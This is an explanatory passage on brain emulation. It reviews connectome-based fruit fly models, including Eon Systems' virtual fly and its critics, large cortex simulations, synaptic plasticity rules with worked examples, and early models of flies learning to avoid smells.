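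That left 734 unknown numbers: a resting voltage and a time constant for each type of cell, and the strength of a single synapse for each pair of connected types. Lappalainen and colleagues found these values by training the network to estimate motion in film clips, using the methods engineers use for artificial neural networks. They stopped training before the tests began, so the training was a way to estimate constants, not a model of how a fly learns.

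The researchers trained 50 versions without using recordings of neural activity, then compared the ten that performed best with results from 26 published studies. The median prediction across versions was correct for all 32 cell types already known to respond more to light or to dark. The versions also predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect motion, as experiments had found.

Lappalainen and colleagues then removed parts of this method and found that accurate predictions needed both the detailed wiring and training on the task. With the real wiring and random values for the unknown numbers, the network still got light and dark right but did poorly on the direction of motion. When they trained it on the same task with only a rough map of which cell types connect, it predicted neural activity poorly.

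The wiring and the training task together did not always determine how a cell would respond. Among the 50 trained versions, which all had identical wiring, a cell called T4c responded to upward motion in some, to downward motion in others, and to no particular direction in the rest. Upward is correct, and those versions did best at the task, but the three groups' average errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, a spread of about 1%. A modeller who didn't already know the correct direction could have used only that small difference to identify it, along with a recording from one of the cells if someone had made one.

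This approach also requires knowing what a circuit does, which supporters of copying hoped would be unnecessary. Researchers have to know that the circuit detects motion before they can train a model of it to do so. That was easy for a part of the fly's brain that people have studied for decades, but it would be much harder for most of the human cortex. Whether machine learning could fill the gaps without such knowledge is a separate dispute, closely tied to the search for learning rules.

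Researchers also disagree about how much detail such models can predict. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports on work by Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin, who compared the predictions of connectome-based models with recordings from the medulla, a part of the fly's visual system. The models were largely right about whether a cell responds more to light or dark spots, but wrong about other properties, such as the size of the area a large cell responds to. Cells with similar connections did not necessarily respond in similar ways. Clandinin thinks these models give a sketch of what a region does but shouldn't be relied on for individual cells.

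### The fly that Eon gave a body

On 8 March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to emulate human brains, said it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video shows a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off itself, and eats. Shiu now works at the company, and the brain in the video is essentially his 2024 model. Andregg (2026) acknowledged in the announcement, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, that the model has no plasticity rules and that the fly can't form long-term memories.

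Two days later, Eon Systems explained how the virtual fly works in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The body is NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes signals from the virtual body and surroundings to the brain model's sensory neurons, calculates the brain's response, and uses a few of its outputs to steer the body. The company had not scanned the fly's body, so it couldn't follow the wiring from the brain to the muscles. Instead, it used slightly modified versions of other researchers' controllers, which had already been trained to imitate the movements of real flies.

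| Behaviour | What the brain model supplied | What other parts supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Walking and turning | Firing of one type of neuron for forward speed and two types for turning | The leg movements, from a controller trained to imitate walking flies |
| Grooming | Firing of neurons that trigger antennal grooming, in response to virtual dust | The movements of the forelegs |
| Feeding | Firing of MN9 and other proboscis motor neurons, in response to virtual sugar | The virtual food and the body's contact with it |
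| Vision | Almost nothing that affected behaviour | Predicted activity from the model by Lappalainen and colleagues |
| Escape | Firing of escape neurons in tests without a body | Nothing yet, since the body cannot perform it |

The brain model therefore influenced when the fly walked, turned, groomed or fed, while the controllers determined how its legs moved. Eon's staff also set by hand how strongly to stimulate each sensory neuron and how much a neuron's firing should affect movements, such as the speed of a turn. Real flies have more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and Eon used only a handful of types. The company describes the visual input as "decorative" for now, and cautions that its results don't prove that structure alone can produce a fly's whole range of behaviour.

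Accounts of the fly's accuracy have been confusing. Andregg credited the uploaded fly with "91% behavior accuracy", while Futurism reported that the researchers' model had predicted the simulated fly's motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. The first figure matches Shiu's 2024 result, in which 91% of 164 predictions proved correct. The second probably comes from the screen, since 101 out of 106 is 95%. Both figures describe a brain model without a body and mostly concern which neurons make a living fly extend its proboscis, so they don't measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

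Bingni Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues responded with a deliberately absurd model. In *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe et al., 2026), they connected the worm's 302 neurons to the body of a fly. They fed signals from the fly's joints into the worm's sensory neurons at random and trained an artificial network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The combined model walked like a fly. Worms have no legs, so the walking can't have come from wiring that evolved for it. They think randomly connected neurons would have worked equally well, because all the learning took place in the artificial network.

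In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, whose laboratory produced the model of the visual system, says that any random network might produce a walking fly if it were connected to NeuroMechFly the way Eon connected its model. Shiu partly agreed, saying that the virtual fly is "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it an embodied model or a digital twin. The magazine also reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to connect the parts, whereas Eon says that it set the links by hand and that the controllers had been trained to imitate flies. Outsiders could not check this from the code when The Decoder published *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, which noted that Eon had released the code for the brain model but not for its connection to the body.

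Brunton's criticism shows that the realistic walking is not evidence of a realistic brain. It applies less to the fly's choices of when to groom or feed, which depend on paths from sensory neurons to command neurons. Shiu and colleagues had already tested those paths in living flies, and shuffling the model's connection strengths had destroyed the feeding path. But if those choices are the evidence for a realistic brain, the video adds little to the 2024 paper. A fairer test of the embodied fly would be to shuffle its brain's connections and see whether it still finds its food. Speaking to The Transmitter, Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested a similar control.

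A newer map could remove some of the guesswork. In September 2026, Google Research, the Janelia research campus and others published a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map to date. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains the circuits that move the legs. John Tuthill, who worked on the digital sphinx, and his colleagues had already simulated the wiring of a fly's nerve cord and identified a circuit that seems to generate the rhythm of walking. With both the brain and the nerve cord in one map, a modeller could trace commands from the brain to the motor neurons and replace at least part of the ready-made controllers. The muscles and the senses of the legs would still need separate models.

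The tested predictions about feeding and grooming all come from the earlier map of a female's brain. Running Shiu's model on the male's brain without changing anything, even the one fitted number, would be an easy way to test whether the method works on a second individual.

### Simulations the size of a mouse or human cortex

Much larger simulations exist. In November 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions described a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The simulation had nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Each neuron had many compartments, each with its own voltage, making it far more detailed than one of Shiu's neurons. Fugaku took about 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

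Around the same time, Markus Diesmann and colleagues at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany showed that on JUPITER, a new European supercomputer, a network of simple spiking neurons could scale to about 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, roughly the size of the human cerebral cortex.

Neither simulation copies a particular brain, because nobody has the map it would need. According to the website of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the largest piece of mouse cortex that researchers have densely reconstructed is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. For the rest of the cortex, modellers know the types of cell in each region and roughly how strongly the regions connect, and they have to generate the individual connections from those statistics. The Fugaku model has about 2,600 synapses per neuron, compared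 with about 4,400 in the mapped piece. Data on the human cortex are scarcer still, and the network for JUPITER was a test of the machine.

Shiu's shuffled fly illustrates why size is a poor guide to what a simulation can do. It had as many neurons as the original and the same mix of strong and weak connections, but it almost never responded to sugar. Similarly, a simulated mouse cortex with statistically plausible wiring might produce realistic rhythms and average firing rates. These are useful for studying how activity spreads or how seizures start, but there is no reason to expect the simulation to contain anything a mouse has learned.

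These projects showed that raw processing speed is no longer the main obstacle to simulating a mammal's brain, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Memory and the speed at which processors exchange data now matter more.

### How the 2025 report grades brain models

Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* summarises the results for 12 landmark simulations. The simulations generally scored well on connectivity and poorly on how well their behaviour had been checked against real animals. None scored highly on everything, and some features were missing from all of them.

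The summary on the report's website lists five requirements for a "minimal brain emulation":

- It includes approximately all of the brain's neurons.
- An accurate map of synapses constrains its connections.
- It represents the diversity of cell types.
- It treats each neuron as at least a point neuron, the kind of simple unit that Shiu and colleagues used.
- It works at the timescale of spikes.

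The list includes neither plasticity nor neuromodulation, so it doesn't support a stricter reading under which only a model that grows and loses connections would qualify. Critics who say the standard doesn't require learning are right about the summary.

Shiu's model comes close to meeting these five requirements. It falls short mainly on the third, because its neurons differ in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit, but otherwise all behave alike. BAAIWorm leaves out more than half of the neurons, and the Fugaku simulation lacks an accurate map of synapses. Shiu is one of the five researchers who set the requirements and, according to their disclosure, owns shares in Eon Systems. Readers therefore have reason to look carefully at a standard that a model without learning could meet, although any minimum standard would leave out important things.

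Leaving out plasticity makes sense if the aim is to reproduce a brain's behaviour over a few seconds, but it makes the standard a poor guide to human-level intelligence.

### Reflexes and memories

The fly models support the assumption of scale separation, at least for simple behaviour. Shiu and colleagues ignored molecules, ion channels and even the shapes of neurons, and could still use their model to identify neurons that control feeding. They needed to know which input neurons detect sugar and which output neuron lifts the proboscis, but they didn't need a theory of how the whole brain works or how a fly decides to eat.

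However, the behaviours they tested are innate. The map came from one fly and the experiments used others, so the predictions could succeed only where the relevant wiring is much the same in every fly. The results are therefore evidence about only a small part of what Sandberg and Bostrom call species-generic emulation. They don't show whether a scan can capture what an individual animal has learned.

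This kind of model may not capture what a fly has learned, because Shiu and colleagues estimated the strength of each connection by counting synapses. When a fly learns to avoid a smell that came with an electric shock, dopamine weakens certain synapses in the mushroom body, a part of the insect brain that stores such memories. If those synapses weaken without disappearing, their number stays the same, and a model built from the count would be the same for a trained fly and an untrained one. The memory might be stored only in the size or chemistry of the synapses.

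Researchers could test this by training some flies to avoid a smell, scanning them along with untrained flies, and checking whether fixed-wiring models of the two groups respond differently to the smell. The models would not need a learning rule, because the flies would have learned before the scan. If the models of trained flies avoided the smell, that would be much stronger evidence that individuals can be copied than anything the feeding circuit can provide. If they didn't, modellers would know they had to measure more than the number of synapses.

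The fly results also don't show how a frozen brain would behave over longer periods. A feeding reflex ends too quickly for most plasticity to matter. Shiu's model stays silent until someone activates a neuron, so it can't show whether uncorrected errors in synaptic strength would destabilise a brain that is always active. Adriane Otopalik, a neuroscientist at Janelia, has a more basic objection. She told The Transmitter that changing with experience is what makes a brain a brain, and that it seems odd to design a model that ignores this.

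## How a simulated brain can change its own wiring

A simulator with fixed wiring repeats one short loop. In the recent whole-fly models, each pass covers a tenth of a millisecond. The program delivers the spikes that are due, adds their effects to the voltages of the receiving neurons, and works out which neurons have reached their threshold. It reads the list of connections but never writes to it. A learning emulator has to write to it, which adds several steps:

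1. After each spike, the program updates a short record of recent activity at the synapses involved.
2. It calculates the level of each neuromodulator, such as dopamine, from the firing of the cells that release it.
3. It feeds these records and levels into the learning rule, which gives a small change in strength for each synapse.
4. It stores the new strengths, so that the next spike has a slightly different effect.
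5. At longer intervals, it adjusts neurons that have become too active or too quiet, and adds or removes synapses.

Mistakes in these steps last longer than mistakes in the original loop. A wrong voltage usually fades within a fraction of a second, but a wrong connection strength stays until something changes it. In the meantime, it affects the spikes that the program uses to calculate the next change.

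### Rules for changing the strength of a synapse

The simplest learning rule is Hebb's, under which neurons that are active together become more strongly connected. Modellers often write it as:

Δw = η · r₁ · r₂

Here w is the strength of the synapse, r₁ and r₂ are the firing rates of the sending and receiving neurons, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets how fast w changes. Firing rates can't be negative, so this rule can only strengthen synapses.

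Spike-timing-dependent plasticity uses the order of individual spikes, as in Bi and Poo's experiments on neurons in a dish. If the two spikes are a time Δt apart, then:

Δw = +A₊ · e^(−Δt/τ) when the sending neuron fires first

Δw = −A₋ · e^(−Δt/τ) when the receiving neuron fires first

A₊ and A₋ are the largest possible changes, and τ sets how quickly the effect shrinks as the gap grows. A program can apply this rule without storing every spike time by keeping one number per neuron, which jumps by 1 at each spike and then decays with time constant τ. When the receiving neuron fires, the synapse's strength increases by A₊ times the sender's number, and when the sender fires, it decreases by A₋ times the receiver's.

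Neither rule takes account of whether the outcome was good or bad. Rules gated by reward split the change into two stages:

de/dt = −e/τₑ + (the change that one of the rules above would make)

dw/dt = η · m · e

Activity first leaves a mark e on the synapse, called an eligibility trace, which fades with time constant τₑ. The synapse's strength changes only if a neuromodulator signal m arrives before the trace has gone. For most learning from reward, modellers set τₑ to about a second, but a rat learning a taste aversion would need traces that last for hours.

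Calcium-based rules go a level deeper. Spikes let calcium into the synapse. A moderate amount over some time weakens the synapse, and a large amount strengthens it. Chindemi, Abdellah and colleagues (2022), in *A calcium-based plasticity model for predicting long-term potentiation and depression*, developed a rule of this type for the cortex, and Ecker, Egas Santander and colleagues (2025), in *Assemblies, synapse clustering, and network topology interact with plasticity*, used it in the following form:

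τ · dρ/dt = −ρ(1 − ρ)(0.5 − ρ) + γ₊(1 − ρ) · H(Ca − θ₊) − γ₋ρ · H(Ca − θ₋)

The variable ρ runs from 0 for a fully weakened synapse to 1 for a fully strengthened one. Ca is a running total of recent calcium, and H is 1 when calcium is above the relevant threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold for strengthening, θ₊, is higher than the one for weakening, θ₋. With the constants that Ecker and colleagues used (τ = 70 seconds, γ₊ = 216.2, γ₋ = 101.5), calcium above both thresholds pushes ρ towards about 0.68 in a fraction of a second. Once calcium falls below both thresholds, only the first term remains, and it slowly moves ρ to 1 if it is above 0.5 or to 0 if it is below, so a brief event can leave a lasting change.

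*The calcitron* presents a simple model neuron that can follow many different learning rules, depending on its calcium thresholds and how much calcium each signal brings in. An emulator might therefore need only one equation for many types of synapse, although someone would still have to find the right constants for each type.

### A worked example

Suppose a synapse follows the spike-timing rule with A₊ = 0.010, A₋ = 0.012 and τ = 20 milliseconds, and that its two neurons always fire 10 milliseconds apart. The exponential factor is e^(−0.5), or about 0.607. The synapse gains 0.0061 when the sending neuron fires first and loses 0.0073 when it fires second. If the two orders alternate, the synapse loses about 0.0012 per round, and one that starts at 0.5 reaches zero after about 412 rounds.

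Now suppose the builders of an emulation have measured everything correctly except A₋, which they set too low.

| Weakening amplitude A₋ | Change per round | What happens to a synapse that starts at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0120 (correct) | −0.00121 | Reaches zero after about 412 rounds |
| 0.0108 (10% too low) | −0.00049 | Reaches zero after about 1,030 rounds |
| 0.0096 (20% too low) | +0.00024 | Grows, and reaches 1 after about 2,060 rounds |

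An error of 10% in one constant makes the emulated synapse fade 60% more slowly than the real one, because the change per round is a small difference between two larger numbers. At one round per second, the real synapse disappears in less than seven minutes, while the emulated one still has a strength of 0.30 at that point. An error of 20% makes the emulated synapse strengthen instead of fade.

Some rules limit this buildup of error. If strengthening is also proportional to 1 − w, and weakening to w, each change shrinks as the synapse nears the limit it is moving toward. The synapse then settles at A₊/(A₊ + A₋), which is about 0.45 with the correct constants and 0.48 with the 10% error, and the gap stops growing. The calcium rule contains similar factors, but it also has a dividing line at 0.5, so a small error can send a synapse to 1 when it should have gone to 0.

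### Why Hebbian learning runs away

Hebb's rule makes itself stronger. Take a receiving neuron whose firing rate is simply the strength of its input times the sender's rate, so that r₂ = w · r₁. Putting this into the rule gives dw/dt = η · r₁² · w, whose solution is exponential growth:

w(t) = w(0) · e^(η · r₁² · t)

A stronger synapse makes the receiving neuron fire more, which strengthens the synapse further. In a network, this spreads from neuron to neuron until all of them fire as fast as they can, somewhat like a seizure. Spike-timing rules can also cause this runaway growth. Setting a maximum strength stops the growth, but if most synapses end up at the maximum, they no longer store anything.

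Homeostatic rules restrain this by pushing each neuron's activity back towards a target. In synaptic scaling, every input to a neuron changes in proportion to its present strength:

dw/dt = κ · w · (r* − r)

Here r is the neuron's firing rate, r* is its target, and κ sets the speed. The rule multiplies all the input strengths by the same factor, so a synapse that was twice as strong as its neighbour stays twice as strong, and the neuron keeps what it has learned. A cruder version holds the sum of a neuron's input strengths constant. The network model in *Challenging the point neuron dogma* uses this version over 24 simulated hours after a learning event, alongside calcium-dependent changes and a rise in excitability that lasts about 12 hours.

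However, Hebbian growth can destabilise a network within seconds or minutes, and Ecker and colleagues cite work showing that the homeostatic changes measured in living tissue are too slow to prevent this. A brain must therefore have some faster restraint, and an emulator needs it too.

Builders would also have to choose the targets. According to Fauth and colleagues, nobody knows whether a target belongs to each neuron or to a whole population, or whether it stays the same after injury or disease. If an emulation gave every neuron the same target, the rule would gradually erase real differences between quiet and busy cells.

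### Growing and removing synapses

All of these rules change the strength of synapses that already exist. To change the connectome itself, many modellers use an algorithm that Markus Butz and Arjen van Ooyen published in 2013, the Model of Structural Plasticity. Each simulated neuron has a number of connection sites, some on its axon for output and some on its dendrites for input. Its calcium level serves as a measure of how active it has been lately, and the number of sites z changes according to:

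dz/dt = ν · (2e^(−((Ca − ξ)/ζ)²) − 1)

This is a bell-shaped curve shifted downwards. Sites grow at up to the rate ν while calcium is between a minimum and a target, and shrink when it is outside that range. The constants ξ and ζ place the curve so that growth is zero at both ends of the range. *Building a realistic, scalable memory model with independent engrams* uses a target of 0.7, with a minimum of 0.4 for output sites and 0.1 for sites that receive excitation. A neuron whose calcium falls to 0.3 therefore keeps growing sites for excitatory input while it loses output sites, and a neuron whose calcium rises above 0.7 loses both kinds.

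A full update, with a step for weak synapses added, works like this:

1. Update each neuron's calcium level from its recent spikes.
2. Use the curve to add or withdraw sites.
3. Where a neuron has withdrawn a site that was in use, delete the synapse and mark the partner's site as free.
4. Pair free output sites with free input sites at random, favouring neurons that are close together, and create a synapse for each pair.
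5. Delete synapses whose strength has fallen below a threshold, and free the sites at both ends.

The memory model gives all its synapses the same conductance, so it does not need step 5. That step comes from algorithms in which learning also changes the synapses.

Pairing neurons takes the most computation. If the program compares every neuron with every other, the work grows as n², where n is the number of neurons. An approximation borrowed from astronomy reduces this growth to n log n by treating a distant group of neurons as a single point, as a gravity simulation can do with a distant cluster of stars. For a billion neurons, that means roughly 30 billion operations instead of a billion billion. Simulations with this method have reached a billion neurons, and *Building a realistic, scalable memory model with independent engrams* considers 100 billion, about the number in a human brain,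 possible in principle.

The algorithm has no explicit Hebbian rule, yet it can store memories. In a 2018 model described by Fauth and colleagues, Júlia Gallinaro and Stefan Rotter stimulated one group of neurons in a network of this type. The group first lost a few synapses because it was too active. When the stimulation stopped, its neurons were too quiet, so they grew new synaptic sites at the same time and connected largely with one another. These extra connections decayed only slowly. An engineer who added such a rule to an emulation just to keep its activity steady might therefore also change its memories.

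Other algorithms replace weak synapses with new ones. In *Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination* (2026), Jones, Richards and colleagues trained networks of four branched neurons to tell apart four classes of input that differed only in which signals rose and fell together. After each training step, the program deleted any synapse whose strength had dropped below one millionth and placed a new one elsewhere at random, so the number of synapses never changed. When they froze the synapses in their random starting positions and let only the strengths change, the networks did worse.

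That result bears on whether an emulation could learn well enough by changing only the strength of its existing connections. Fauth and colleagues cite a related model by Andreas Knoblauch and others, in which rewiring let a sparsely connected network store many more memories than changes in strength did. The model also reproduced the spacing effect, in which people remember more when they spread out their practice, because the intervals gave new synapses time to grow. Both models support the idea that a sparse network eventually needs new connections. But their networks had no useful wiring at the start, whereas a scanned adult brain would have wiring built up over decades. Jones and colleagues also used gradient descent, the standard training method for artificial networks, rather than a rule observed in synapses.

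The opposite worry is that an emulation which kept replacing synapses would lose its memories. In models, memories can survive this turnover in at least two ways. Two neurons are often joined by several synapses, and under a Hebbian rule these can sustain one another, so the connection can outlast any single synapse. A memory can also be stored across a group of neurons, where the exact connections matter little as long as activity can still spread through the group. In both cases, the memory lasts only if the learning rule keeps repairing it, so, as with drift, copying the turnover without the repair could be worse than copying neither.

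### What current simulators can do

Most simulators build the network first and then run it. They usually store each neuron's outgoing synapses, with their targets, strengths and delays, in one continuous block of memory because a computer can read such blocks quickly. Inserting a synapse into a full block means moving everything after it or copying the block somewhere larger. Spike-timing rules also need a second index of each neuron's incoming synapses, which the program has to keep consistent with the blocks. On a supercomputer, the two neurons may be on different processors, whose records of the synapse must match. Simulators can reduce the copying by leaving empty slots in each block, but this uses more memory.

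*A flexible framework for structural plasticity in GPU-accelerated sparse spiking neural networks* (2025) notes that such simulations are also rare because they have to run long enough to capture wiring changes that take hours and days. The paper extends GeNN, a simulator for graphics processors, so that users can write their own rewiring rules and divide the work between graphics and ordinary processors. The October 2026 review by Fauth and colleagues compares GeNN with other systems.

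| System | Support for rewiring |
|---|---|
| NEST | Runs the Butz and van Ooyen algorithm without stopping the simulation; other rules can add or remove synapses only between stretches of simulation |
| ANNarchy | Adds or removes synapses when a condition is met, on ordinary processors only |
| Arbor | Supports rewiring through a looser link to the simulator |
| Brian 2 | Can change a synapse's status during a run but cannot create or delete one |
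| GeNN | Runs user-defined rewiring rules on graphics processors |
| BrainScaleS-2 | Analogue brain-inspired chip; a digital processor on the chip handles the rewiring |
| SpiNNaker | Digital brain-inspired hardware; both generations have run rewiring |

Researchers have not yet agreed on common benchmarks for rewiring, so it is hard to say which approach is fastest. Fauth and colleagues also want rewiring simulations to move beyond point neurons, because where a synapse can form depends on the shapes of axons and dendrites. Rewiring software exists, but the largest learning simulations of realistic circuits do not yet use it and change only the strengths of the synapses they start with.

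### Ten minutes of rat cortex

The most detailed of these comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss programme to simulate brain tissue. Ecker and colleagues modelled 2.4 cubic millimetres of a young rat's cortex, in a region that processes touch. The model has 211,712 neurons with realistic branching shapes and about 313 million synapses between excitatory cells, most of which could change under the calcium rule. Its wiring comes from data on cell types and shapes, not from a scan of one animal. For ten minutes of simulated time, the researchers sent one of ten input patterns into the model every half second through simulated fibres from the thalamus.

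Activity stayed stable throughout, without any homeostatic rule. About 7% of synapses changed, mostly in the first minute or two. More weakened than strengthened, but the increases were larger, so the two roughly balanced. Ecker and colleagues also applied an ordinary spike-timing rule to the same 35 million spikes, and it kept changing strengths at the same pace for the full ten minutes. In another test, they started the model in an overactive state, in which neurons fired in synchronised bursts. The calcium rule weakened synapses on average and ended the bursts within a minute.

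Adding biological detail therefore removed the need for one extra mechanism, at least over ten minutes. An emulation built from simpler neurons might need a separate stabilising rule to do what calcium does here, which matters when choosing how much detail to include.

The burst of change in the first minutes may also have been the model moving away from an artificial starting point, which would be less encouraging. Ecker and colleagues started the synapses at either 0 or 1, in proportions that depended on the cell types they joined. A scanned brain could have a similar problem. If the scanned strengths did not quite fit the learning rule, the emulation would adjust them as soon as it began to run, and might overwrite memories in the process.

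The model learned only in a limited sense. During the run, a group of neurons that had responded to two different patterns split into two groups, one for each pattern. Groups of neurons also became active in a more consistent order, even though single neurons became slightly less reliable. In the model, a connection tended to be stronger if many other neurons sent signals to both of its ends, and the researchers confirmed this prediction in the mapped cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. But the model had no task, reward or behaviour, and it left out neuromodulators, changes at inhibitory synapses and all rewiring. The run took 2.35 million processor-core hours, about four times as many as the version with fixed connection strengths, partly because it recorded the state of every synapse each second.

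### Flies that learn to avoid a smell

The fruit fly offers a better test, because biologists know which synapses change when it learns that a smell comes with a shock. These synapses are in the mushroom body, where each smell activates a small set of Kenyon cells. Kenyon cells connect to output neurons, some of which promote approach and others avoidance. When a shock accompanies a smell, dopamine weakens the synapses between that smell's Kenyon cells and the approach neurons, so the smell no longer drives those neurons as strongly.

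Asis (2026), in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, added this to a version of Shiu's whole-brain model with 139,248 neurons. Only the 18,674 connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons could change. After each pairing of a smell with punishment, a connection onto an approach neuron changed by:

Δw = −η · k · d · w₀

Here k is the Kenyon cell's firing rate, d is the dopamine neurons' firing rate, w₀ is the connection's original strength, and η is 0.000005. If the Kenyon cell fires at 50 spikes a second and the dopamine neurons at 100, the connection loses 2.5% of its original strength, then recovers 1% of whatever it has lost.

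After 30 pairings of a smell with punishment, the approach neurons' response to that smell fell from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes a second, while their responses to two other smells changed little. When Asis then paired a second smell with punishment, the model learned the association 85.5% as strongly as an untrained model did, and kept 88% of what it had learned about the first. The model learned almost nothing with the rule switched off, or with each synapse using the activity of a randomly chosen Kenyon cell.

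To unlearn an association, the brain model needed a rule that could strengthen synapses as well as weaken them. Asis connected the model to a virtual body and alternated two kinds of training, one with dopamine after the smell (punishment) and one with dopamine before it (reversal). In real flies, the synapses strengthen when dopamine comes first. With a rule that included this strengthening, the virtual fly slowed from 2.14 to about 0.2 millimetres a second after each round of punishment and returned to 97% of its original speed after each reversal, four times in a row. With the rule that could only weaken synapses, it recovered less than half its speed after the first reversal and almost none after the later ones. Both rules produced the same result in the first round of punishment, so testing only that round would not have distinguished them. The code for the virtual fly is not public,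 so others can't yet check this part.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, used a map of 172,433 neurons that includes the nerve cord. They first ran a control that Eon's virtual fly lacked, comparing the real wiring with a version that kept each neuron's number of connections but shuffled its partners. Across nine arenas, their fly reached 95% of the odour sources with the real wiring and 18% with the shuffled wiring. However, a hand-written rule steers the fly, and the brain mainly supplies a single number for how attractive the smell is. When the researchers fixed that number at its normal value, even the fly with shuffled wiring usually reached the odour sources.

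In the simulation, 8,377 connections could then weaken while a punishment signal was on. Each connection had an eligibility trace that faded with a time constant of 0.2 seconds. Before training, all 20 simulated flies reached the smell. After six training episodes of six seconds each, they all turned away from it. The learning rate had a sharp threshold. At 0.00001 all 20 flies still reached the smell, and at 0.00003 none did, but from 0.0001 to 0.08 the outcome hardly changed. An error in a learning rule can therefore reverse behaviour near a threshold but have little effect elsewhere.

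### Learning rules need the right activity

At first, Minnick and colleagues' flies avoided the smell just as much when they had been punished without any smell, so they had not really learned about it. The activity rule was the cause. Under it, about two-thirds of the Kenyon cells fired even without a smell, and the learning rule weakened their synapses along with the rest. Asis ran into a similar problem, in which every smell produced nearly the same pattern of activity.

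Both traced it to a group of excitatory neurons in the antennal lobe, where signals from the fly's smell receptors first arrive. In living flies these cells act largely through electrical synapses. Neither model includes those, and both treated the cells' chemical synapses as full-strength excitation. Minnick and colleagues reduced the cells' output to 15% of the original. All 20 flies then kept approaching the smell after punishment alone, while punishment paired with the smell still turned all of them away. Asis reversed the sign of 44 of the cells and multiplied the signals into the Kenyon cells by eight. With a factor of six, the model learned the first smell about half as well and the second about a quarter as well.

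The conclusions also depended on Asis's choice to drop all connections made of fewer than five synapses. With those connections restored, the neurons that promote avoidance changed their responses too, and learning a second smell no longer did extra damage to the memory of the first. The model therefore could not show whether one memory interferes with another in a real fly.

*When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) tested how a model of fly learning depends on seven quantities that nobody has measured. The model covers only the mushroom body and its inputs, has 6,281 neurons, and learned 60 smells one after another, each with a reward or a punishment. Liu ran it with 200 different settings for the seven quantities, and learning accuracy reached 80% in fewer than half of them. The conclusion that the fly learns better because it has separate dopamine neurons for reward and punishment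 held up well. The advantage of the real wiring from Kenyon cells to output neurons did not. That wiring gave better results than a shuffled version when Liu was free to choose the settings, but worse results when the settings had to agree with data from living flies.

The result depended on what share of the active Kenyon cells belonged to one subtype. Imaging suggests about 44%, and at that share the model with the real wiring did not learn at all. Flies do learn, so the model must be missing something. The results of Asis and of Minnick and colleagues deserve some caution too, since their models also learned only after the researchers had adjusted the activity by hand.

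### How long these models run and what they learn

| Model | Neurons | What can change | Simulated learning | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecker and colleagues | 211,712 | Roughly 300 million synapses | 10 minutes without a break | More distinct responses to ten patterns |
| Asis | 139,248 | 18,674 connections | 160 seconds, in blocks of 20 | To avoid a punished smell, and to unlearn this |
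| Minnick and colleagues | 172,433 | 8,377 connections | 36 seconds, in episodes of 6 | To avoid a punished smell |
| Liu | 6,281 | Connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons | 60 smells in sequence | Which smells came with reward or punishment, in some settings |

All of these runs are much shorter than a working day. The fly models were also stable partly by design. Fewer than one in a thousand of the connections in Minnick and colleagues' fly could change, and those could only weaken, to a minimum of zero. Asis kept the strength of every changing connection within fixed limits and, in the tests with two smells, restarted the neurons from rest for each trial. Ecker and colleagues let far more of their model change, which makes its ten minutes of stability more impressive, but they repeated the same ten patterns throughout. No one has shown that a realistic circuit stays stable when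 most of its synapses can change and its surroundings keep changing.

The fly models' learning resembles that of real flies. Like real flies, Minnick and colleagues' model extended its learning to other smells roughly in proportion to how many types of smell receptor those smells shared with the punished one. But this is a single kind of memory. Asis could not test learning from reward, because sugar did not activate any of the model's 307 reward-related dopamine neurons. In both whole-fly models, the researchers supplied the punishment signal instead of having it come from the simulated fly's own senses. According to Asis, at least four public software projects have also added learning to models built from fly connectomes, including one that covers a male's entire nervous system, but nobody had written them up as studies.

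*A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) kept the fly's connections but made the strength of each one adjustable, and trained the network on problems such as 38 + 45. It shows that a network with a fly's wiring can learn skills that flies never acquire. The result is limited evidence of how a fly's brain would learn, because the training adjusted the strengths separately for each task.

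Like the earlier model of the fly's visual system, the models that follow the fly's own learning rules depended on knowledge that isn't in a wiring map. Their builders had to know which synapses store memories of smells, which dopamine neurons signal punishment, and which output neurons lead the fly to approach or avoid a smell.

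## Whether the brain's learning rules can be found without understanding the brain

Supporters of emulation hoped to copy a brain without knowing what its circuits are for. The builders of the learning flies knew this about the mushroom body because biologists have studied it for decades, but nobody knows as much about most of the human cortex. If people can find the cortex's learning rules only by working out what its circuits are for, copying a brain that learns would require understanding it, and emulation would lose its main advantage over other ways of building intelligent machines.

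Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain as part of his research on AI safety, argued in 2023 that this is how things stand.

### Why a missing part is hard to find

Byrnes doubts the plan of measuring how each neuron turns inputs into outputs, mapping the connections and running the result. He expects the first attempts to fail. Researchers who know what a circuit does can then judge which details it could do without and where to look for the fault. Without that knowledge, they can see that the model doesn't match the data, but any of thousands of molecules might be the reason.

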